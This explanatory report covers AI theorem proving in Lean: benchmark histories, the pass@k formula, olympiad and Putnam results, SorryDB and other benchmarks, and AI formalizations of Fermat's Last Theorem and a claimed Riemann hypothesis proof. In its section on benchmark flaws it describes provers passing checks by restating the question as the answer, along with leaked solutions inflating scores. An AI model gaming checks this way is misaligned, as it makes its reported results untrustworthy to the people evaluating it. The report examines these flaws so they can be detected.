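For PutnamBench, the 2024 result comes from a post by Tsoukalas (2024) on the Lean community's chat server. Most of the 2025 results come from *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, two lists on Wizwand, a site that aggregates benchmark scores. The Aleph Prover results come from successive versions of Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the developer's page about the system. The total number of problems changes because the maintainers added more.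 The dates for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover are the systems' release dates.

| Date | System | PutnamBench problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | best of several methods | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts for GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 (7%) | 1,024 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 (50%) | – |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 (70%) | – |
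| December 19, 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 (88%) | – |
| December 22, 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 (95%) | about $54 |
| January 6, 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 (99%) | about $68 |
| August 25, 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 (100%) | about $74 |

PutnamBench scores rose from under 1% to over 90% in 17 months. The rise took about eight months from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the last system in the table to score below 10%. miniF2F scores took three years and ten months to rise from 29% to over 90%. miniF2F has no comparable starting point below 10%, because the earliest Lean system that Jiang and colleagues list scored 29%.

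Most of the rise in miniF2F scores came late. None of the listed systems beat 41% between May 2022 and July 2024, and then the record rose by 45 percentage points in a year. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have given a badly wrong forecast for that year.

Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to 100% for the results to separate them. On miniF2F, Hilbert's 99.2% and Seed-Prover's 99.6% differ by a single problem. High scores on miniF2F have also become cheap. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and solved every miniF2F problem with one run per problem, at an average cost of 17 cents each. The problems are the same, but the agent wrote its proofs for Isabelle, so the result doesn't belong in the Lean table.

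Logical Intelligence spent $49,714 to get a perfect score on PutnamBench's 672 problems. Individual problems cost between 9 cents and $1,469. The average proof took six hours to find and was 924 lines long.

### More attempts, higher scores

Many of the scores above are pass@k scores, the share of problems a system solves given *k* attempts at each. For a model that writes whole proofs, an attempt is one complete proof.

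The direct way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but then luck has a large effect. A steadier method is to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count how many are correct, *c*. The estimate for that problem is then the chance that a random selection of *k* of the *n* attempts contains at least one correct proof:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
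```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The numerator counts the selections that contain only failures, and the denominator counts all selections. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 of them succeed:

```
pass@1 = 1 − C(8,1) / C(10,1) = 1 − 8/10   = 20%
pass@5 = 1 − C(8,5) / C(10,5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%
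```

The model is the same in both lines, and so are its ten attempts. Only the number of tries that count toward the score has changed. (The simpler formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 67% for five attempts if *p* is the observed rate of 2 in 10. That shortcut comes out too low on average.)

Published results show the same effect, though usually a weaker one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 82.4% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, according to Leang and colleagues, and 88.9% with 8,192. Making 256 times as many attempts solved about 16 more problems.

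The gap between the average attempt and pass@k also shows how a model's successes are spread across problems. On the 30 easier olympiad-style problems that Kung and colleagues used to test LEAP, 4.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts succeeded. If every attempt at every problem had a 4.6% chance of success, the model would have solved nearly all of them with 128 attempts at each. It solved only six, so its successes were concentrated on a few problems, and it could not solve the others in any realistic number of tries.

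More attempts explain some of the rise in the tables, since the record miniF2F results used 8 attempts in 2021 and thousands in 2025. But scores also rose a great deal at similar numbers of attempts. HyperTree Proof Search reached 41.0% with 64 attempts in 2022, even though each attempt was itself a tree search. In 2026, Leang and colleagues' small model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 86.1% with 32 plain attempts. Most of that difference must come from better models and training data.

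The *k* in pass@k no longer means much for agents. In a Lean chat server thread where Xue (2026) had asked about provers, one participant pointed out that a model can now call the Lean compiler as a tool, read the errors and revise before it submits anything. Logical Intelligence, for example, launched Aleph Prover once per problem in each run, but the prover called Lean 2,538 times per proof on average and 37,061 times for one proof. The company also relaunched it on unsolved problems with higher spending limits, from $100 up to $1,000 and then $500 more for the last few. Dollars spent or tokens used are a better basis for comparing such systems, though few of the older papers report either.

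### Olympiad results

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six new problems each year, so a system that attempts them when they are released can't have seen the solutions. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points, the equivalent of a silver medal. Jiang and colleagues explain that experts first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own symbolic language. AlphaProof took days, longer than the nine hours contestants get in total.

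In July 2025, systems from Harmonic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, proposes lemmas in prose, searches for their proofs in Lean, and uses a separate solver for geometry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used general-purpose models that wrote their proofs in prose. General-purpose models had caught up quickly, since Google had needed Lean to reach a silver-medal score a year earlier. People had to read and grade the prose proofs, whereas Lean checks formal proofs automatically.

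Despite the equal scores at the olympiad, models did much worse in Lean than in prose on Kung and colleagues' easier problems. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs 55.2% of the marks, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing Lean in one pass, averaged 4.6%. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof of each problem and asked only for a translation into Lean, the share solved in 128 attempts stayed at 20%. A low score on a one-pass Lean test can therefore be a very poor measure of a model's mathematical ability. The same model did far better with LEAP's feedback and lemmas.

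The December 2025 Putnam competition also tested provers on new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other 4 in the following days. The best human score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2. Kung and colleagues later ran several systems on the same problems. LEAP solved all 12, Aristotle solved 9 in two runs, and Hilbert solved 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro without a harness solved none in 128 attempts.

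### What a high score can hide

Lean benchmark scores depend on formal statements, which people sometimes write incorrectly. At PutnamBench's launch, Tsoukalas said his team had cross-checked its translations but that errors were likely to remain. Two years later, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph Prover had found 28 problems whose Lean version did not match the English. The company checked each correction by hand, and the maintainers accepted all 28. Those problems make up 4% of the benchmark, more than the gap between the top scores of 2026. A wrong statement can raise or lower scores, because it may be much easier than the original problem or impossible to prove.

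miniF2F has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores in their list come from different versions of the formal statements, as well as different versions of Lean and Mathlib. This hardly matters for a rise from 29% to 99%, but it makes small differences between systems meaningless.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give an example of a faulty translation. Some children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the question is how many children there are. An AI translator dropped the condition that each child gets 4, so the Lean statement required only a number that divides 12. Lean then accepts a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 6. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong, and Lin and colleagues use this to test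 translations. The test flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and at least 6.1% of those from open-weight translators. The true error rates are probably higher, since a wrong statement can still have only one provable answer.

Many contest problems, including about 60% of Putnam problems, ask contestants to find an answer, such as a number or a formula, and prove that it is correct. Lean can only check a definite claim, so people who write benchmarks normally put the correct answer in the formal statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that finding the answer can be the hardest part. They kept the answers separate from the statements so that researchers can test a prover with or without them. Most work on provers still assumes that the answer is known, according to Lin and colleagues.

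If the answer is left blank, a prover can fill it in by restating the question. Asked for all real numbers *x* with *x*² = 4, it can answer "the set of all *x* with *x*² = 4", and Lean accepts this because it is true. To rule this out, the tester needs a reference answer to compare with or a rule about the form of the answer. Lin and colleagues, for example, require any new answer the prover proposes to be an integer or a decimal.

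Solutions in a model's training data can inflate its benchmark score, and such leaks are hard to detect. PutnamBench's maintainers publish no Lean proofs, to keep them out of training data. But prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, and a model that has memorized the key idea only has to write the proof in Lean. Leang and colleagues tested for leaks by altering the miniF2F problems, for example by generalizing or rewording them. Every prover they tested scored lower on the altered versions. Some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than leaks, since a generalization can be harder to prove than the original.

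Leakage may also have inflated Hilbert's score. Hilbert solved 70% of PutnamBench in September 2025, but only 4 of the 12 new Putnam problems in Kung and colleagues' test, even though they gave it a newer Gemini model. If its true success rate were 70%, it would do that badly only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the 2025 problems may have been unusually hard for Hilbert and the two tests may have allowed different amounts of search. But it is still a good reason to trust results on new problems more than those on old ones.

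The contest problems in miniF2F and PutnamBench use mathematics that Mathlib has contained for years, so a prover can score 100% on both without writing a definition or learning one specific to a project. In some systems, skill transfers poorly even between these two benchmarks. Leang and colleagues' larger model scored 93.0% on miniF2F but solved only 93 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, or 14%.

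### SorryDB: unfinished proofs from real projects

Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) built the *SorryDB* benchmark from the `sorry` placeholders that people leave in their Lean projects. Their program collects each open goal and its surrounding code from 78 public repositories. A prover has to fill in that one gap. The program then inserts the answer into the project, compiles it, and checks that no `sorry` or equivalent trick remains.

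This design deals with several of the problems above. The prover has to work with whatever definitions the project uses. Most of the goals have no published proof that could have leaked, and Letson and colleagues can keep adding new ones. But nobody has proved most of these statements and some may be false, so the highest possible score is unknown.

The January 2026 version contains 5,663 tasks. Letson and colleagues tested provers on 1,000 of the most recent ones. Of these, 562 came from projects that formalize a particular theorem or theory, and the rest came from teaching materials, libraries, software tools and benchmarks.

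| Prover | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Kimina-Prover (8 billion parameters) | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| A fixed list of standard Lean tactics | 8.4% | – |

The baseline in the last row, a list of tactics with no AI, solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 did in one attempt. Some gaps in real projects are easy, and their authors hadn't got around to filling them. The systems solved different tasks, so together they solved more than any one did alone.

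The best system overall was an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash. Letson and colleagues found that feedback from Lean mattered most, which fits the results on harnesses in the previous section. Kimina-Prover did badly partly because specialized provers are trained to prove whole theorems rather than to fill a gap in the middle of an existing proof.

### FormalProofBench: graduate mathematics

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams, in subjects such as analysis, algebra, probability and logic. Each problem comes with a prose version and a Lean statement, and a harness lets the model use tools. Ravi and colleagues keep the problems private so that they can't end up in training data. In March 2026 the best general-purpose model solved 33.5%, and the others were well behind.

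Vals AI runs *ProofBench* and maintains its public leaderboard. A proof that fails to compile gets no partial credit. The research group Epoch AI charts the leaderboard's results but leaves out Aristotle, which runs in its own harness. The chart therefore compares general-purpose models under common conditions and doesn't show the best result any system can get.

The published scores on SorryDB and FormalProofBench are from early 2026. Current models would almost certainly score higher, given how much newer models improved on older ones in Jana and colleagues' tests.

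### Lean Eval: theorems from the research literature

Lean's developers host a benchmark with much harder problems, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. Anyone can propose theorems that are difficult to prove in Lean but can be stated with Mathlib and perhaps a page of extra definitions. Most have a known proof in prose, so the main task is formalization. The organizers wanted most of the problems to be too hard for public models at launch. They usually dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

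Anyone can also submit solutions. The organizers keep each statement in a file that solvers can't change, and a program called a comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that statement. Under the rules in lean-eval's *Lean Eval*, a solution counts if the comparator accepts it. Readable code earns no points and there is no common spending limit, so the ranking shows what a team proved but not how efficiently.

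ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 solved problems, and Axiom Math's prover led a later version with 264. The organizers added many problems in between, so part of the increase comes from having more to solve. But the solved problems include some remarkable results, such as proofs that there are exactly 17 wallpaper groups (the kinds of symmetry that a repeating flat pattern can have) and that the Mandelbrot set is connected. Another is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set in space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension 3. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025.

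Some problems require the solver to write definitions as well as proofs. One leaves the definitions of an algebraic curve's genus and its Jacobian (a higher-dimensional object built from the curve) as `sorry`. The solver has to define both and then prove a series of theorems about them. The last theorem states a property that distinguishes the Jacobian from all other objects of its kind, so a convenient but wrong definition is unlikely to pass. Axiom's prover solved this problem too.

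## How did AI get from contest problems to Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis?

Most benchmarks score a prover on one statement at a time. Formalizing a major theorem can require writing thousands of definitions and lemmas that build on each other, and a bad choice early on can spoil weeks of later work. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work. Over the 14 months from September 2025, AI systems took over a growing share of it and began to prove statements that nobody had proved before.

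### Gauss and the prime number theorem

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to *x* is roughly *x* / log *x*. For *x* = 1,000,000 the formula gives 72,382, and the true count is 78,498. In January 2024 two mathematicians, Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich, started a project to formalize the theorem in Lean, including a strong version that limits the size of the error. The strong version is easiest to state for a weighted count of primes, ψ(*x*), which adds log *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to *x*. For example, ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.8, because 2, 4 and 8 are powers of 2, and 3 and 9 are powers of 3. The theorem says that for some positive constants *C* and *c*, and all *x* from 2 upward,

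```
|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · exp(−c · √(log x))
```

After 18 months of work, volunteers had partly formalized the strong prime number theorem in Lean. Gauss, an agent from the startup Math Inc., then finished the formalization in three weeks. The company announced the result, which runs to about 25,000 lines of Lean, in September 2025.

Gauss worked from an outline in which mathematicians had broken the argument into steps, and experts guided it as it worked. The mathematics was also old, since Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved a bound of this form in 1899. Still, a person working alone would need many months to write 25,000 lines of this kind of Lean. Based on Hales's estimate, people on the Kepler project averaged 25,000 lines per work-year.

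### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of which can be stated in a sentence. Like olympiad problems, they usually need few definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Google DeepMind's repository of formal conjectures includes many of them.

In November 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle wrote a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124 in about six hours. The proof turned out to solve an easier version of the problem, and the harder version stayed open. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus discovered Lean proofs of nine Erdős problems.

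The number of Erdős problems a system has solved is hard to interpret, because strong mathematicians tried and failed for decades to solve some of them, while others had received hardly any attention. But on May 20, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

### The unit distance conjecture

Place *n* points in the plane. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart?

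A square grid with a spacing of 1 does fairly well, because each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. You can do better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance, such as √5, becomes the unit. Each point has eight neighbors at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the steps can go in any direction. It has 16 neighbors at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and 32 at distance √1105. Larger grids have room for longer distances, at which each point can have still more neighbors, so the number of unit pairs grows slightly faster than *n*.

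Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for every ε > 0, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model's construction exceeds this bound for some fixed ε and arbitrarily large *n*.

Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains that the construction rests on a 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich. They showed that some number systems can keep growing forever even under tight restrictions on each extension. Several mathematicians to whom OpenAI had given early access said they had checked the argument and believed it.

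Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes the solution as a novel use of known techniques, on a problem where most experts expected the existing construction to be essentially the best possible. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, similarly wrote that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", as Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports. Both descriptions would also fit many good papers by people. Gowers also thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

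Buzzard's first question was whether anyone had formalized the counterexample, and nobody had. Less than a week later, according to the Xena Project post, he got an email about Logical Intelligence's system from Michael Freedman, another Fields medalist and the company's chief science officer. The first Lean version of the disproof assumed one theorem without proving it. Lean allows this as long as the assumption is explicit. One way to write such a result is, schematically:

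```lean
theorem disproof (h : DeepTheorem) : ¬ UnitDistanceConjecture := by
  ...
```

The kernel then checks that the conjecture fails if `DeepTheorem` holds. This assures mathematicians who already trust the deep theorem that the rest of the argument, often the part they were worried about, is sound. Removing the assumption requires formalizing the theorem's proof and any prerequisites that Mathlib lacks.

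The formalization was complete by June 26 (37 days after OpenAI's announcement) and assumed no unproved results. It was written in three weeks and is 1.2 million lines long, more than twice the length of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### Two short counterexamples

In July 2026, another counterexample settled a question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes, which are roughly groups whose elements are the solutions of polynomial equations. Its Lean proof is 1,076 lines long, and the unit distance formalization is more than a thousand times as long.

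A counterexample is a single object, so if Mathlib already has the definitions needed to describe it, a proof that it works can be mostly calculation. Schneier on Security gives the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture as the clearest case of an answer that was hard to find and easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture is that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the derivatives of its formulas, is a nonzero constant, then other polynomial formulas undo the map. A single map refutes this if its determinant is a nonzero constant and two different inputs give the same output. A computer can check both conditions with school algebra.

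Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the opposite extreme, because its proof relies on large theories that Mathlib lacked.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Although the theorem can be stated using only arithmetic, its proof requires a great deal of twentieth-century number theory. The proof is by contradiction, starting from an assumed solution. Older proofs cover the exponents 3 and 4, so it is enough to consider a prime exponent *p* of at least 5.

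1. From the supposed solution *a*^*p* + *b*^*p* = *c*^*p*, build the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*^*p*)(*x* + *b*^*p*), which mathematicians call a Frey curve.
2. Use work by Barry Mazur to show that this curve has no point of order *p*, meaning a point that returns to the starting element after *p* additions under the curve's own kind of addition. This keeps an algebraic object attached to the curve, its Galois representation, from breaking into simpler pieces.
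3. Show that the curve is modular, which means that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. Wiles did this, partly with Richard Taylor. Their argument starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which gives a weaker kind of match, and strengthens it.
4. Apply a theorem of Ken Ribet's. If the Frey curve is modular, a second and much simpler modular form must also exist. But there is no modular form of that kind, so there was no solution.

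Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* that Claude formalized this 1990s argument, following an exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, while he is formalizing a more modern proof. The agents had to develop large theories, including Fontaine theory for step 3 and enough of Mazur's work to complete step 2. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem left to formalize on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100, a challenge that had stood for 20 years.

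Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia built Prove2Me, started the project to see whether Claude could make any progress on the proof. Anthropic says the result went further than he expected. After the early runs failed and the project moved to Prove2Me, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days. About 7% of its lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed runs.

Peng's mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions. Anthropic gives two examples: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". In both, Peng told the agents which part to work on next without giving any mathematical argument. The agents needed much less help than Gauss did a year earlier, though they had a published proof to follow.

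The project used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a language model writes. That is more than 6,000 tokens a second across all the agents over 11 days, and an average of about 200,000 for each of the 30,300 theorems they proved. It is also about 460 tokens for each of the 13 million lines. A typical line of Lean contains far fewer, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages and discarded attempts.

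Few outsiders could pay for a run this large, but smaller ones are affordable. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers ran agents on three personal Claude subscriptions. The agents took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Buzzard told Anthropic that its proof showed AI-written formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon", which was far from obvious a year earlier. When a proof has thousands of results that build on one another, an awkward early definition makes everything that depends on it harder to prove. The agents' definitions were good enough for them to finish the proof.

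### From August to November on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the primes are spread. The zeta function is the sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...
```

when the complex number *s* has a real part greater than 1, and there is a standard way to extend it to all other values except *s* = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½.

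If he was right, the error in the weighted count ψ(*x*) is never much larger than √*x*, a much tighter bound than the one in the strong prime number theorem, which Gauss formalized. For *x* = 10^100, with all the constants in both bounds set to 1 for illustration, the strong prime number theorem limits the error to about one part in four million, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about one part in 2 × 10^45.

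In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the attempt it proved a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the argument while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, formalized it in Lean. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes but judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week before, an assessment that was reasonable in August but out of date by late November.

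Alpöge was also working on the Navier–Stokes problem with Tristan Buckmaster, who posted about their progress hours before OpenAI announced its own result on September 8. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that both projects relied heavily on Lean.

Then in October, OpenAI published an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in a paper under the company's name. This statement is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Human experts worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

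On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a number theorist and a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem.

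### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

According to Torres's (2026) roundup, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta describes the work as taking months of repeated, expert-guided sessions with Claude. Kakaes contrasts this with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each. The earliest step that Alpöge dates is from October 6, so the final approach seems to have taken about six weeks to develop.

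By his own account, Alpöge found a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and he steered the project toward a similar setting for the zeta function. Claude then did much of the rest in areas where he had little expertise, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Quanta Magazine's column, this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed the knowledge of the person guiding it. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the proof with a less expert partner, so it's hard to say how much credit belongs to each.

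*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, explains the overall strategy. It starts from a smoothed measure of how far the primes stray from their expected distribution:

```
G(y) = Σ_{n≤y} Λ(n)·(y/n − 1) − y·log y + (1 + γ)·y
```

Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the average growth of the sum and leave the fluctuations. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to *G* whose height grows like *y*^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. So if every relevant zero has real part ½, no wave grows faster than √*y*. The hypothesis implies that (*G*(*y*) − log 2π)/√*y* stays between about −0.046 and 0.046 for large *y*.

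The proof runs in the other direction, from a limit on the fluctuations to the position of the zeros:

1. Take a suitable weighted combination of sums like *G* and show that it stays below *x*^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, on intervals that run from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) with *Y* as large as you like.
2. Suppose that some zero has real part greater than ½. Its wave would eventually push the combination above this limit, so there is no such zero. An upper limit is enough for this, because every wave goes up as well as down.
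3. Use a known symmetry, which pairs each zero with another on the opposite side of the line at ½, to rule out zeros on the left as well.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, and the atlas lists some of the tools used there. The argument chains together about √*x* theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. It also uses Galois representations, which also appear in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and bounds related to Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number systems.

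Number theorists who looked at the proof early on were struck by how much mathematics it uses. Torres quotes Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of theorems and conjectures that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. The individual tools are mostly established mathematics, but mathematicians had not seen how to combine them into a proof, and the central estimate was new.

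### A proof without a paper

Alpöge released only Lean code and a four-page note. He had tried generating a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it unreadable. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note made no sense and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

The formalization was enough for the Lean and Mathlib communities to certify the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the statement and the proof were both correct. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain the proof. As Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

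Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. He finished the first version a day after the announcement and a second version, 265 pages long, the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the guide as work in progress. It reduces the main estimate to thirteen statements in classical language, which are much easier to study than the proof's 17 million lines, but it doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

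*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, lists the proof's exact size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, each a single Lean file. The longest chain of modules in which each one imports the next has 203 links. According to a community analysis that Jay (2026) summarizes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them mature theories that Mathlib had never included. Only one of the files contained any comments.

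### Lines per day

It's tempting to measure progress by how fast each project produced Lean code:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, up to May 2026 | 2.2 million | almost nine years | about 700 |
| Strong prime number theorem (Gauss) | 25,000 | three weeks | about 1,200 |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1.2 million | three weeks | about 57,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | about 1.2 million |

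By this measure, the Fermat agents worked about 1,700 times as fast as all of Mathlib's contributors together, and about 20 times as fast as the unit distance project three months earlier. But line count is a poor measure of mathematics, and the Riemann proof is the best evidence of this.

On November 25, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a much shorter proof he had made with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, with identical statements. One edition of the proof has about 76,000 lines of code, and another, written to be readable, has about 300,000.

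Jay's headline gives a 99.5% reduction, which is slightly overstated because it compares only lines of code in the new version with all lines in the old one. With comments and blank lines counted in both, the compact edition has about 113,000 lines and the original is about 150 times as long. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine.

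The original was long mainly because its proofs were roundabout, not because it contained unused code. Before Sernau's release, volunteers had tried to shrink it with tools that delete anything the final theorems don't depend on. They could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau says he replaced definitions with what they stood for, which gave one long, flat proof. He then looked for simplifications across the old module boundaries and organized the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all of the new Lean code.

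The way agents work naturally leads to long proofs like the original. An agent that sees only part of a project can often prove a slightly different version of a lemma faster than it can find and adapt an existing one. It also has little reason to tidy code that the kernel already accepts. Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, look for the most general version of each result and cut repetition, which can make the library shorter.

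For a fairer comparison, suppose the Fermat proof could shrink by the same factor of 150. It would then have about 85,000 lines, or roughly 7,700 for each of the 11 days, which is still 11 times the rate at which the whole Mathlib community has worked. This estimate is rough, since the proof may not shrink as much and shortening it would take time. But it suggests that AI was faster than human formalizers and that most of the factor of 1,700 comes from padding.

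Calendar time is a better measure than code length, because verbose code doesn't inflate it. People expected the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but the successful run took 11 days. For the Riemann hypothesis, a commenter on the news, jychang, had already done about 70% of a short version in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version came out, according to Jay. He was working alone, with a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription.

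## What does "checked in Lean" establish, and what does it leave open?

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for it within a day. They already had a list of things to check. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by an AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

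1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it pass only because of a bug in the kernel?

### What the formal statement means

Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement, which amounts to this:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
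```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem can compile and still be false. If it allows any numbers in `ℕ`, which includes 0 in Lean, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody can prove the false statement, and the mistake will probably come to light when somebody tries. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If the statement excluded zero but accidentally required *a* = *b*, it would be true and easy to prove, since 2*a*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ would make the *n*th root of 2 rational, which it is not.

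A mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line statement at a glance, but checking is much harder when the statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions that do not belong to any of the infinite families.

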